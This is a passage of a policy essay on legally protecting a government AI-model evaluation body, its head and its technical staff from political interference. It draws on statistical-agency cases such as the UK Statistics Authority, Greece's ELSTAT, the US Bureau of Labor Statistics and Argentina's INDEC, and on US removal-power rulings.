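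The same Secretary promotes American technology abroad. Under this bill, an alarming finding could force him to halt a major company's product or explain why he had not, so he would have far more reason than he has now to want a milder finding. The more power a bill gives to block models, the more it needs to protect the people who test them, and that is harder when the testers and the power to block are in the same department.

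### Two British statutes with a track record

The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 moved responsibility for official statistics from ministers to a board, now called the UK Statistics Authority. The board has a legal objective to promote and safeguard statistics that "serve the public good", and it reports to Parliament. It produces statistics through the Office for National Statistics and checks other departments' statistics against a code of practice, with separate staff for each job.

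The authority's most visible protection is its habit of correcting ministers in public. In September 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, wrote to Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, calling his claim that Brexit would return £350 million a week to British control "a clear misuse of official statistics". Johnson disputed this and kept his job, but any newspaper could print the letter beside the claim. An AI evaluation body with a similar role could publicly correct a minister who quotes a finding without its conditions.

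Legal protection has not guaranteed good statistics. No minister had interfered with the Office for National Statistics when it suspended its main employment estimates in October 2023 because too few people were answering the survey. A well-protected AI evaluation body could also produce unreliable results if it lost its best engineers or relied on tests that have become too easy for current models.

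The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 is closer to what AI evaluation needs, because it covers an official body that has to report unwelcome news at set times. The act established the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the British economy and public finances and judges whether the government is on course to meet its own targets. The OBR has "complete discretion" in carrying out its duty, but it must act objectively, transparently and impartially. The Treasury may give it guidance but may not prescribe its forecasting methods. The OBR has a right to government information, and it must publish its reports and lay them before Parliament. The Chancellor, the finance minister, needs the consent of a Commons committee to appoint its chair.

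The act also requires the OBR to take the government's policies as given and bars it from examining what alternative policies would do. An AI evaluation body could accept a similar limit.

In September 2022 the new Chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without an OBR forecast, although the OBR had offered to prepare one. This was lawful because the act required at least two forecasts a year, but not one before every large announcement. The gap let Kwarteng bypass the OBR without altering a forecast or dismissing a forecaster. Investors sold British government bonds heavily, partly because they had no official figures to judge the plan by.

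Parliament closed the gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024. The Treasury must now request a forecast before announcing measures above a set size, currently 1% of national income, with an exception for emergencies. If the Treasury announces such measures without a forecast, the OBR must tell the Commons committee and prepare a report. The duty to test in H.R. 9363 has the same gap as the 2011 act, because no specific event triggers it.

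### Provisions for a stronger statute

In plain words, a stronger act for an AI evaluation body would contain roughly the following.

1. The body is a separate legal entity. Only an act may abolish it, merge it or move its functions to another department.
2. Its purpose is to find out what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards work, and to report this. It does not promote the AI industry, negotiate trade or license models.
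3. It tests every model that passes a published threshold, whatever company or country the model comes from. If it cannot test one, it tells the legislature why within 30 days.
4. The minister may set priorities by a written, published direction, but may not exempt a company, suspend the duty to test, or direct methods and findings.
5. The minister appoints the head with the legislature's consent, for a fixed term, and may remove the head only for stated reasons.
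6. When the post falls vacant, the deputy takes over at once with full powers. A deadline for naming a successor applies to every vacancy.
7. The body publishes its findings, and may withhold only details that would help an attacker or expose a trade secret.
8. A test result belongs to the body, even if a company supplied the model. A company that quotes a result in public thereby agrees to publication of the rest, subject to provision 7.
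9. Every six months the body sends the legislature a list of the tests it has started, finished, published and withheld. Secret entries go to members with security clearance.
10. An outside reviewer examines the body every five years. The act itself does not expire.

In an American version, the full Senate would have to give the consent in provision 5, because the Constitution does not let a single committee veto an appointment. If Congress kept the centre inside NIST, provision 1 could still fix its location and duties, but the protection would be weaker.

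The six-monthly list is important because courts are unlikely to enforce a duty to test. A member of the public would struggle to show that the lack of an evaluation had harmed them personally. With the list, a legislator could at least see in September that a model released in March had no test listed, and ask why.

Companies would resist provision 8 most. If a body depends on voluntary access, a developer that cannot veto bad results may stop supplying models, which is presumably why H.R. 9363 includes the consent clause. The risk is real, but a permanent veto concedes too much in return for access. A fairer bargain would let the company check a draft for trade secrets and ask for a delay of, say, 60 days to fix a flaw, after which the body would publish its results even if the flaw remained.

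## Protecting the head from dismissal

A law can require an evaluation body to test every powerful model, but the body's head still decides how thoroughly to test and what the report concludes. A minister who can dismiss the head at will can influence those decisions without issuing a direction. Collin Burns and Chris Fall had no legal protection from dismissal at the US centre, and H.R. 9363 would give their successors none. Legislators have five main ways to protect the head of a public body, and politicians have found ways around all of them.

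### Five protections and the ways round them

A fixed term lets a head serve under a government that did not choose them. The timing of the term matters as much as its length. Suppose elections come every four years and each head serves four years, starting midway between two elections. Every government then inherits a head for two years and appoints one successor. A six-year term spreads appointments less evenly. If heads start in years 1, 7 and 13, the government elected in year 4 waits three years to appoint one, and the government elected in year 8 never does. Appointments also become uneven when a head leaves early, unless the successor serves only the rest of the term. In Britain, where elections have no fixed date, a single term of six or seven years would outlast any Parliament. The term should not be renewable, because a head who hopes for a second one has a reason to please whoever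 will grant it.

A fixed term alone stops only routine replacement after an election. For-cause protection allows removal only for stated reasons, which in American statutes are usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A minister can stretch those words, for example by calling a late evaluation neglect. An act for an AI body should therefore state that a finding, a choice of method or a decision to publish is never a ground for removal. It should also require written charges and a hearing before an independent tribunal, and keep the head in post until the tribunal rules.

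Without that last rule, the protection can come too late. Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, had statutory protection against dismissal without cause when President Trump fired her in March 2025. She spent most of the next 15 months out of office while the courts considered her case. A minister can also avoid a formal removal by pressing the head to resign or leaving the head in post with nothing to do.

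A government finds it harder to install a loyalist if the legislature must consent to the appointment or if the choice must come from an independent panel's shortlist. After Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in 2025, he nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the bureau, but withdrew the nomination amid opposition from some Republicans (Mutikani, 2026). However, consent to an appointment does not prevent a later dismissal, and a government that cannot get its preferred candidate approved may nominate nobody.

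Under automatic succession, the law names the deputy, normally a career official, as acting head from the first day of the vacancy, so the minister cannot pick a friendlier stand-in. A minister can get round this by replacing the deputy first, or by leaving the acting head in place indefinitely. Acting heads who want the permanent job, or who could lose the temporary one at any time, have good reason to avoid displeasing the minister. US law normally limits acting service in Senate-confirmed posts to 210 days, but the limit does not apply while a nomination is pending, and a failed nomination starts a new 210 days. Giving the acting head the same protection as a permanent head after, say, 120 days would be better, because a minister would then gain little by leaving the post vacant.

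The weakest of the five is a duty to publish reasons for a removal. US law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without doing so. That September, a federal judge ruled the removals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors who had sued, because the president could give notice and remove them again a month later. Still, if a government respects the notice period, 30 days may be enough for the head to finish and publish a report already in draft, and a legislative committee can check the published reasons against the facts.

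### The Soviet census of 1937

The Soviet Union counted its population on 6 January 1937 and found about 162 million people. Planners had projected about 180 million, and Stalin had publicly claimed 168 million for the end of 1933. Much of the gap came from the famine of 1932–33, which killed millions and which the government denied. The census also asked about religion, and more than half of the adults who answered said they were believers, despite years of government campaigns against the churches.

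In September the government annulled the census, alleging gross violations of statistical science. By then the secret police had arrested Olimpy Kvitkin, who ran the census bureau, and Ivan Kraval, the head of the statistical administration. The state executed both men and sent some of their colleagues to labour camps.

The Soviet statisticians had almost no legal protection. In 1930 the government had merged their office into the state planning agency, so the count embarrassed the agency that was supposed to oversee it. But a statute would hardly have helped, because no court would have enforced it against Stalin. For-cause protection works only if a judge can rule against the government and the government will obey.

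The authorities held a new census in January 1939. Stalin announced a population of 170 million in March, before the statisticians had finished their work, and the official total came to 170.6 million. Demographers who later worked in the archives concluded that this figure was too high, probably by two or three million. The purge suppressed the 1937 results, which stayed secret until around 1990. It also changed the 1939 results, because everyone working on that census knew what had happened to the people who ran the previous one.

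### Andreas Georgiou and the Greek deficit

Georgiou, a statistician at the International Monetary Fund, became head of ELSTAT, Greece's statistical office, in August 2010. Earlier Greek governments had reported deficits that proved far too low, and a new law had just made the office independent. In November 2010 he raised the estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6% to 15.4% of national income. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the new figure.

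Georgiou stepped down in August 2015 after five years, citing the enormous personal and professional toll, according to Protothema's *Greek statistics chief steps down as talks underway* (2015). He was not dismissed, but he came under pressure through the criminal courts. Amstat News' *Georgiou Requests Reopening of ‘Violation of Duty’ Case* dates the first investigation to September 2011 and the charges to 2013.

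Georgiou faced charges of inflating the deficit and so harming the country, which carried a possible life sentence. Courts cleared him repeatedly, most recently in 2019. He was also charged with breach of duty because he had not asked ELSTAT's board to approve the revised figures before he sent them to Eurostat. A court acquitted him of this in 2016, but another convicted him in 2017 and gave him a suspended two-year sentence, which became final in 2018. A third court convicted him of "simple slander", an offence that covers true statements that damage someone's reputation (Amstat News, 2023).

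The European Court of Human Rights ruled in March 2023 that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial in the breach-of-duty case. The Greek Supreme Court later agreed to reopen the case. In September 2026, fifteen years after the investigation began, Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l'uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court had annulled the conviction.

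Andreas Georgiou's protection as president of ELSTAT, the Greek statistical office, failed partly because it covered dismissal but not prosecution. It also failed because the rules seemed to conflict. The European code of practice for statistics gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for its figures, but the Greek courts treated the figures as a matter for the board. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025) reports that a deputy prosecutor at the Supreme Court accepted in 2025 that the convicting court had misinterpreted the code.

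Xafa, a former IMF official and a supporter of Georgiou, argues that both of Greece's main governing parties found it convenient to blame austerity on an inflated deficit instead of on their own policies. Greek ministers said they could not comment on cases before the courts. The principle is respectable, but it did not require the government to challenge the European ruling, as it did in June 2023 before withdrawing the challenge a month later.

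Greek politicians could punish Georgiou more easily than they could withdraw his figures, because an outside institution had checked the figures and lenders relied on them. The Economist's *The hounding of Greece’s former statistics chief is disturbing*, written after the 2018 ruling, notes that Eurostat had verified both the figures and the method, and that Greece's government and creditors still accepted the method.

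The head of an AI evaluation body would be more exposed to prosecution than Georgiou was, because the work involves classified information and trade secrets, and a hostile prosecutor could treat an ordinary report as an unlawful disclosure. An act should therefore give the head sole authority to approve findings, immunity from criminal and civil liability for findings made in good faith, and a paid legal defence. The immunity should not cover bribery or invented results.

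### Erika McEntarfer and the July jobs report

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that the US economy had added 73,000 jobs in July, when forecasters had expected about 100,000 (Fortune, 2025). It also cut its estimates of the jobs added in May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later Trump ordered the dismissal of the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the figures.

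McEntarfer had no statutory protection when the president dismissed her. The statute says that the commissioner serves four years "unless sooner removed" and lists no grounds for removal. Presidents had mostly left commissioners alone, but only by custom. The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8, and her term, which began in January 2024, ran well into the next presidency, but neither fact limited the president's power to remove her.

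Axios' *Trump fires labor statistics chief after weak jobs report* (2025) reports that the bureau named William Wiatrowski, a longtime official, as acting head. He led it for about a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, in a single 51–47 vote that also covered dozens of other nominees.

There is no evidence that anyone manipulated the figures after the dismissal. Mutikani notes that the bureau later reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation. On the day of Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions since those before McEntarfer's dismissal. This is good evidence of independence in practice, because the bureau had recently seen that such revisions could get its head dismissed.

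The bureau's structure probably explains much of this. The commissioner is its only political appointee, and career staff produce the same figures every month by published methods. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change of method and the bureau would announce it in advance. The dismissal may still have done other harm. In Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* (2026), the economist Heidi Shierholz argues that whistleblowers would expose actual meddling, and that lost public trust and withheld resources might do more lasting damage.

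An AI evaluation body could not count on the resilience of the BLS. Its tests change with every generation of models, it has no monthly series in which a sudden break would stand out, and its head makes many more choices about what to measure. A new BLS commissioner who wanted better employment figures would have to change a published procedure that many economists watch, while a new head of an AI body could make the next model look less capable by approving a smaller token budget for its tests. Replacing the head would therefore probably affect an AI body's findings more than it affected the BLS's. That makes legal protection from dismissal more valuable, but American law has made it harder to provide.

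### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The US Constitution describes how the president appoints senior officials, but impeachment is the only method it gives for removing them. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court considered a law that required the Senate's consent to remove a postmaster. President Wilson had fired Frank Myers, the postmaster in Portland, Oregon, without that consent. The Court struck down the law and held that the president must be able to remove executive officers.

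In 1935, the Supreme Court made a large exception to the president's power to fire officials. President Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without giving any of the reasons the statute required. Humphrey died, and his executor sued for back pay. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC did work of a legislative and judicial kind, such as writing reports for Congress and advising courts, and exercised no part of the president's executive power. Congress later gave for-cause protection to the members of dozens of commissions.

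The Court narrowed the exception over the following decades. In 1988 it accepted that the FTC's powers had been at least partly executive even in 1935. In *Seila Law* (2020) it rejected for-cause protection for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders. The same protection for the sole director of an American AI regulator would therefore have been hard to defend six years before the latest ruling.

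In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioners, and it overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts argued that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, that officials who use it act on the president's behalf, and that voters can hold the president responsible only if the president can remove those officials. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and the majority considered these powers plainly executive.

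The three dissenting justices replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal, that early American opinion on it varied, and that Congress had relied on protected commissions for more than a century. They also objected to the exception the Court made the same day for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld for-cause protection for the Federal Reserve's governors 5 to 4, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration lost because it had not let Governor Lisa Cook argue her case. An AI body could not easily use this exception, because it rests on the history of the country's first central banks.

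### What remains for a body that only investigates and reports

The majority in *Slaughter* says Congress may have independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. It notes that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it cites an earlier distinction between suing on the government's behalf and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. Justice Thomas did not join the part of the opinion that cites this distinction, but five justices did.

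An evaluation body that tests models and reports to Congress seems to fit that description. Elsewhere, however, the same opinion calls investigative powers "quintessentially executive". The two passages are compatible if an investigation's purpose determines whether it is executive. Investigating a company to enforce a law against it would be executive, while studying a subject so that Congress can legislate might not be. The Court has not said whether testing an AI model is executive, and the answer probably depends on how Congress designs the body.

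- **A regulator that can block a model.** The SAFE AI Act and similar bills would create one. It would use government power against private companies, so for-cause protection for its head would almost certainly fail.
- **A centre inside the Commerce Department.** H.R. 9363 has the Commerce Secretary appoint the director, who would probably count as an "inferior officer", a lower-ranking official supervised by a senior one. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the ruling did not directly address such officers. The Court had previously allowed protection for those with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. A director who manages a laboratory and sits in White House policy meetings fits that exception badly.
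- **A separate body that reports to Congress.** If it relied on voluntary access and could not make rules or impose penalties, it would have the best case for a protected head. The case would weaken if the Commerce Department began to base export controls on its results, because the government could then argue that the body was helping to execute the law.

The GAO, Congress's audit office, is a model for the third design. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that such an official may not exercise executive power, because Congress controls the removal. That limit would barely restrict a body that only tests and reports. But the body would depend on Congress instead, and the *Slaughter* majority warns that freedom from the president often means more obedience to legislators.

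Congress could include for-cause protection even if a court might later strike it down, provided that the other protections would still work without it. When the Supreme Court has found a removal clause unconstitutional, it has generally struck out the clause and left the rest of the agency intact. The risk is that legislators will give a body more power than they otherwise would because they expect its head to be independent, and that the body will keep that power after a court removes the protection.

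Other tools remain available whatever the courts decide. A fixed term is lawful if the president can end it early, though it then sets a maximum length of service but no minimum. Congress can require Senate confirmation. The Congressional Research Service also suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. This could backfire for evaluators, because a president who wanted no findings could fire enough members to deny the commission a quorum. Requiring a supermajority to cancel a test or withhold a report would work better, because an empty commission could then do neither.

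### Where courts still enforce the protection

In Canada the protection is still enforceable. Since 2017 the Chief Statistician has held office "during good behaviour" for up to five years, and the cabinet may remove them only for cause. In 2004 the government dismissed Michel Vennat, the president of a state-owned development bank, who also held office during good behaviour. The Federal Court set the dismissal aside two years later because the government had not treated him fairly.

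An act creating an AI evaluation body should protect the post of head itself, not only a seat on its board. Canadian law protected membership of the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission but not its presidency. In late 2007 the commission, under Linda Keen, refused to let a reactor at Chalk River restart without a required backup power connection for its cooling pumps. The reactor made much of the world's supply of medical isotopes, and Parliament passed an emergency law to reopen it. In January 2008, the night before Keen was due to appear before a parliamentary committee, the government removed her as president, though she remained an ordinary member. The Federal Court upheld her removal in 2009.

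Hungary ended the term of its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, more than two and a half years early by replacing his office with a new authority in January 2012. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, which requires that a data protection supervisor be able to serve the full term unless the law's grounds for removal apply. The ruling did not return Jóri to office, and his term had only months left. EU law gives no similar protection to the head of the EU AI Office, who is a Commission official.

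## Protecting the technical staff

Career staff probably helped keep the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures honest after its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, was dismissed. A government that wants to influence an evaluation body can therefore leave its head in place and target the staff who do the measuring. It can reassign them, move their posts into a category with fewer rights, dismiss them or let their contracts lapse. A head who is legally protected from dismissal still can't publish the results of a hacking test if the few people who know how to run it have left.

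### Argentina's price index

Argentina's statistics office, INDEC, compiles the country's consumer price index. In 2006, when inflation was close to 10%, Guillermo Moreno, who ran the government's price controls, pressed the office for the names of the shops whose prices it recorded. The law required INDEC to keep those names secret, and Graciela Bevacqua, who was in charge of the index, refused. She has said that Moreno also wanted her to drop the decimals from the monthly inflation rate. Doing so would have turned a monthly rate of 1.9%, which compounds to about 25% a year, into 1%, which compounds to less than 13%.

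Early in 2007 the government replaced Bevacqua with Beatriz Paglieri, a former adviser to the finance minister. The whole office got a new director in August, according to a column in the Buenos Aires Times (2026), so the intervention began with the head of one index and reached the head of the office months later. INDEC's staff union called a strike in March over the "manipulation" of the index. By the presidential election that autumn, counts of the staff sacked since then ranged from 13 to 19, according to GlobalCapital's *Argentine voters elected a new president last week — or did they?*.

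Argentina's official inflation rate for 2007 was 8.5%, but a group of displaced INDEC experts put it at 22%, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's statistics reliability again on the spotlight* (2008). The experts had reason to think badly of their successors, but outside estimates later showed a similar gap. In early 2012 PriceStats, a company that measures inflation in many countries, put Argentina's annual rate at 24.4%, against an official 9.7%. It estimated that goods that cost 100 pesos at the start of 2007 cost 237 by then, compared with 144 according to INDEC's figures.

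The low figures also saved the government money, because it had issued bonds whose value rose with the index. On 100 pesos of such debt, it owed 108.50 after one year at the official rate and would have owed 122 at the experts' rate.

In 2011 Moreno's office began using a law against misleading advertising to fine private economists who published their own estimates. Each fine was 500,000 pesos, about $125,000 at the time. GlobalCapital's *Argentina* quotes a letter in which the government claimed that the law bans any publicity "that contains inexactitudes". Those fined included Bevacqua, who by then was compiling her own index. Opposition members of Congress had parliamentary immunity, so they responded by announcing the average of the private estimates every month. Courts later overturned several of the fines.

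The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over its data in 2013, the first time it had done this to any country. The government that took office in December 2015 put Jorge Todesca, one of the economists Moreno had fined, in charge of INDEC. The government declared a statistical emergency, and INDEC published no national inflation figure for months while its staff rebuilt the index. Bevacqua returned as technical director, but LatinNews reports that she lost that post too, on 16 February 2016. A new index for greater Buenos Aires appeared in June, the IMF lifted its censure in November, and a national index followed in 2017.

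The case suggests that legal protection has to reach at least one level below the head, to whoever runs each test. It also shows how slowly a measuring office recovers, even when the government wants it to. A half-year gap is bad for a price index and could be worse for AI evaluations, because it could cover two generations of models. Bevacqua could rebuild her index outside the government because anyone can walk into a shop and write down prices, but an AI body's former staff would need access to unreleased models to continue their work.

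### The American vaccine committee

Outside experts who advise an agency can also come under pressure. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), private insurers and Medicaid must cover the vaccines ACIP recommends, and a federal programme buys them for children.

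On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He said the committee had conflicts of interest and that only replacing every member would restore public trust. He named the first replacements two days later. The new committee voted to change the long-standing recommendation that every newborn get a hepatitis B vaccine (Georgetown Center for Children and Families, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026). In January 2026 a CDC memo cut the number of routine childhood vaccine recommendations from 17 to 11.

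The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge found they would probably succeed in showing that both the remaking of the committee and the January changes were unlawful. According to Groom Law Group's *Court stays the updated childhood vaccine recommendations*, the judge suspended the memo, the appointments of 13 new members and every vote the new committee had taken. The judge remarked that only about six of the 15 new members had meaningful experience, according to History of Vaccines. The government appealed in April and asked in June for a quick hearing.

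The ruling came nine months after the dismissals and did not reinstate the 17 members. It left the committee almost empty, which is better than having an unlawful committee but still leaves it unable to function properly. Kennedy also did not need to alter any findings, because he could replace the people who made the recommendations.

An AI body that uses an outside panel to approve its methods would be open to the same move. Staggered terms help only if nobody can end them early. ACIP's members served overlapping terms, but Kennedy ended them all in a day. If a 15-member panel replaces five members a year and the law forbids earlier removal, a minister needs two years to appoint a majority.

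### Schedule Policy/Career

Most established US federal employees have a right to notice before their agency dismisses them, and can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains that the law excludes posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character" from these protections. In October 2020, President Trump first ordered agencies to move career posts into that category, under the name Schedule F. President Biden revoked the order, and Trump revived it in January 2025 as Schedule Policy/Career.

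The first transfers took effect on 3 June 2026. They covered about 8,000 employees in over 4,800 positions, 97% of them at or above the top grade of the general pay scale (Bednar 2026, *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*). The government had originally estimated 50,000.

These employees can no longer appeal to the board against a dismissal, demotion or suspension. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that they also can't take whistleblower retaliation claims to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent investigator. Each agency has to set up its own process instead, so an employee who accuses a superior of retaliation complains to the superior's department.

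The government has a reasonable case that the old rules were too slow. The White House order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026) says that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct, and only a quarter believe they could remove one for serious underperformance. An evaluation body that can't remove bad engineers will run bad tests. *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that, according to the Office of Personnel Management, which sets staffing rules, the new job category also prohibits loyalty tests and political discrimination. But that ban protects staff much less when the agency accused of breaking it decides whether it did.

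The four position descriptions that the order lists for NIST, the US centre's parent institute, are all for policy advisers, so the order does not appear to cover the engineers who test models. Scientific jobs are not exempt, however, since the CDC's list includes epidemiologists and physicians. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the official interpretation extends to people who work with guidance or other policy proposals that are not yet public. This could include an evaluator who helped draft NIST's testing guidance.

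Bednar expects further transfers. *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reports that by August the department was looking for more posts to reclassify. Unions and other groups are challenging the scheme in court. In one of their cases, the *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, argues that the scheme strips career posts of protections Congress mandated. The scheme appears to have still been in force in early December 2026, with no final ruling on whether it is lawful.

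A separate dispute could matter more for technical staff. The administration has dismissed some career employees by citing Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president executive power, and argues that civil-service law can't prevent this. If the courts agreed, a government could dismiss an evaluator without reclassifying the post. In June a full federal appeals court agreed to hear a case on the question (Wagner (2026), in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*). In October Judge Jesse Furman rejected the argument, saying it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (Wagner (2026), in *Judge*). On 4 December Wagner (2026), in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*, reported that another such case could proceed.

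### What surveys show about self-censorship

Self-censorship leaves little trace, so the main evidence comes from anonymous questionnaires. In 2007 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, sent one to 5,419 scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency and received 1,586 replies (29%). Of those who replied, 889 said they had experienced at least one kind of political interference in the previous five years, and 492 (31%) said they could not voice concerns inside the agency without fear of retaliation.

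Scientists with a complaint are more likely to answer such a survey, so 31% may be too high for the whole agency. But even if every scientist who didn't reply felt free to speak, the 492 would still be 9% of everyone the group asked. The true share could also be higher than 31%, because frightened people may not trust a promise of anonymity and those who have already resigned don't get the questionnaire.

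The group's 2018 survey reached more people, but its percentages are less reliable. It went to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies, and 4,211 (about 7%) replied. Hundreds said they had avoided working on climate change, or using the phrase, without anyone ordering them to. This is good evidence that self-censorship happened, but it doesn't show how common it was. At that response rate, if 20% of respondents report something, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 1.4% to 94%.

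The EPA's inspector general surveyed the agency's staff the same year, and the results are harder to dismiss as advocacy. They suggest that staff can distrust a policy even when it is good on paper. The survey received 4,320 replies, a response rate of 23.5%. Among those who felt able to judge, 56% were satisfied overall with how the agency carried out its scientific-integrity policy, its rules against altering or suppressing findings, but 59% were dissatisfied with its culture of scientific integrity.

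All three surveys asked people what they had experienced or felt, and none checked whether a finding had changed. An AI evaluation body could still have an outside organisation ask the same questions every year, since a sudden rise would be informative even if the level were uncertain. In a team of 30, only the outside organisation should see the results, because managers could guess who had written what.

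### Why AI evaluators are easy to remove

AI evaluators are often specialists on short contracts, so a government can remove them without dismissing anyone. Suppose a body has 30 evaluators on three-year contracts, with ten contracts ending each year. If ministers stop renewing contracts, a third of the team will be gone after one year and two-thirds after two.

This has happened to other American scientists. The CDC employed just under 1,000 specialists under Title 42, a law that lets health agencies hire experts from outside the ordinary civil service for terms of up to five years, which agencies had routinely renewed. According to union representatives cited in *Skilled scientists at these government agencies are quietly being let go* (Rogin, 2025), nobody whose term expired after February 2025 had been able to renew it, though some scientists at the National Institutes of Health got short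 extensions. When CDC staff asked where the instruction not to renew came from, their managers could say only that it came from above. The health department replied that it was "not pursuing mass dismissals of working scientists", but that does not rule out letting them go one at a time as their terms expire.

The Commerce Department's layoff rules cover staff on fixed terms and those in NIST's own personnel system (Department of Commerce, 2025). But layoff rules don't normally apply when a contract reaches its end date. British law protects these staff somewhat better because it treats not renewing a fixed-term contract as a dismissal. An employee generally needs two years' service to challenge a dismissal as unfair, a period due to fall to six months in January 2027.

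New recruits are also exposed because American agencies can dismiss staff in their probationary period, usually the first year or two, far more easily than established staff. Any AI body that has just expanded will have many people on probation. In early 2025 the government dismissed about 25,000 probationary workers. A court found that the Office of Personnel Management had acted wrongfully, but the government appealed and argued that the workers were "simply out of luck", according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck': Feds Defend Layoffs At 9th Circ*.

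AI evaluators have one advantage over price statisticians because companies want to hire them, often for much more money. Someone who can find another job in a fortnight has less to fear from a minister. But the team is also fragile because its members can leave so easily. A minister who wants a test to fail may be able to drive out the engineer running it with a month of pointless meetings or a transfer to another city. In 2019 the US Agriculture Department moved two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City, and most of the staff it told to relocate left instead. The acting White House chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, called this a wonderful way to streamline government. In October 2026 a judge blocked a further plan to relocate about 2,600 of the department's employees while a legal challenge continues (Heckman, 2026, *A judge just put USDA’s employee relocation plans on ice*).

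Resignations can do as much damage as dismissals. More than 700 people left NIST in 2025, according to the American Institute of Physics. They left for many reasons, and few of these people evaluated AI.

### Choosing protections that fit

Congress has paid some attention to recruiting technical experts, and H.R. 9363 includes a capped power to hire them. Protecting them is a separate problem, and there are five main ways to do it.

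| Protection | What it prevents | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent civil-service status | Dismissal without a stated reason | Reclassification, relocation or layoffs |
| Academic-style tenure | Dismissal over findings, since peers judge the case | Removing the person's budget, team or access |
| Secondment from a university | Loss of the person's career | Ending the secondment or threatening the university's grants |
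| Appeal to an outside board | A superior judging their own decision | Leaving the board without members |
| Right to record dissent | A false appearance of agreement | Cancelling the report |

Permanent status suits the people who keep the body's methods consistent from year to year, such as its statisticians and the managers of its test environments. It suits specialists less well, because many want to stay only two or three years and the skills needed to test models change quickly. Tenure has the same drawback, but more strongly. A body with 30 posts could perhaps give tenure to the four or five people who lead its test teams, which would have covered someone in Bevacqua's position.

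A university secondment gives a specialist a safe job to return to. Under a US law on staff exchanges, a professor can work at a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four, while remaining the university's employee. But the agency can still disrupt a test by sending the professor home partway through. The protection is also weaker when the government is willing to punish universities, as the Trump administration did in 2025 by freezing research grants.

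A fixed term of perhaps five years, with strong rules about how it ends, would suit most specialists better. A panel of technical peers would decide on renewal a year before the term ended, and the contract would renew automatically if the panel missed that deadline. Non-renewal would count as dismissal, and the specialist would get written reasons and a right of appeal. Managers would need a person's consent or a recorded reason to move them off a test in progress. These rules would also make it harder to remove weak evaluators, so the panel should be free to refuse renewal for poor work.

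How well a right of appeal protects staff depends on who hears the appeals. The Merit Systems Protection Board lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and more than 3,500 cases piled up. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably also remove its members at will. An AI body's staff would be safer if their appeals went to a panel of arbitrators whom the minister does not appoint, and if they could go to court when the panel has no members.

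**The right to record dissent** is the easiest protection to provide, and it protects the finding as well as the person. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees who disagree with a document file a written objection. Managers must answer it, and the employee can ask for it to be made public. In 2016, Janet Woodcock, a senior official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), decided to approve a drug for muscular dystrophy against the advice of the agency's reviewers. One of them, Ellis Unger, appealed and lost, but the FDA published the dispute with the approval, so doctors could see that the agency's own scientists thought the evidence was too weak.

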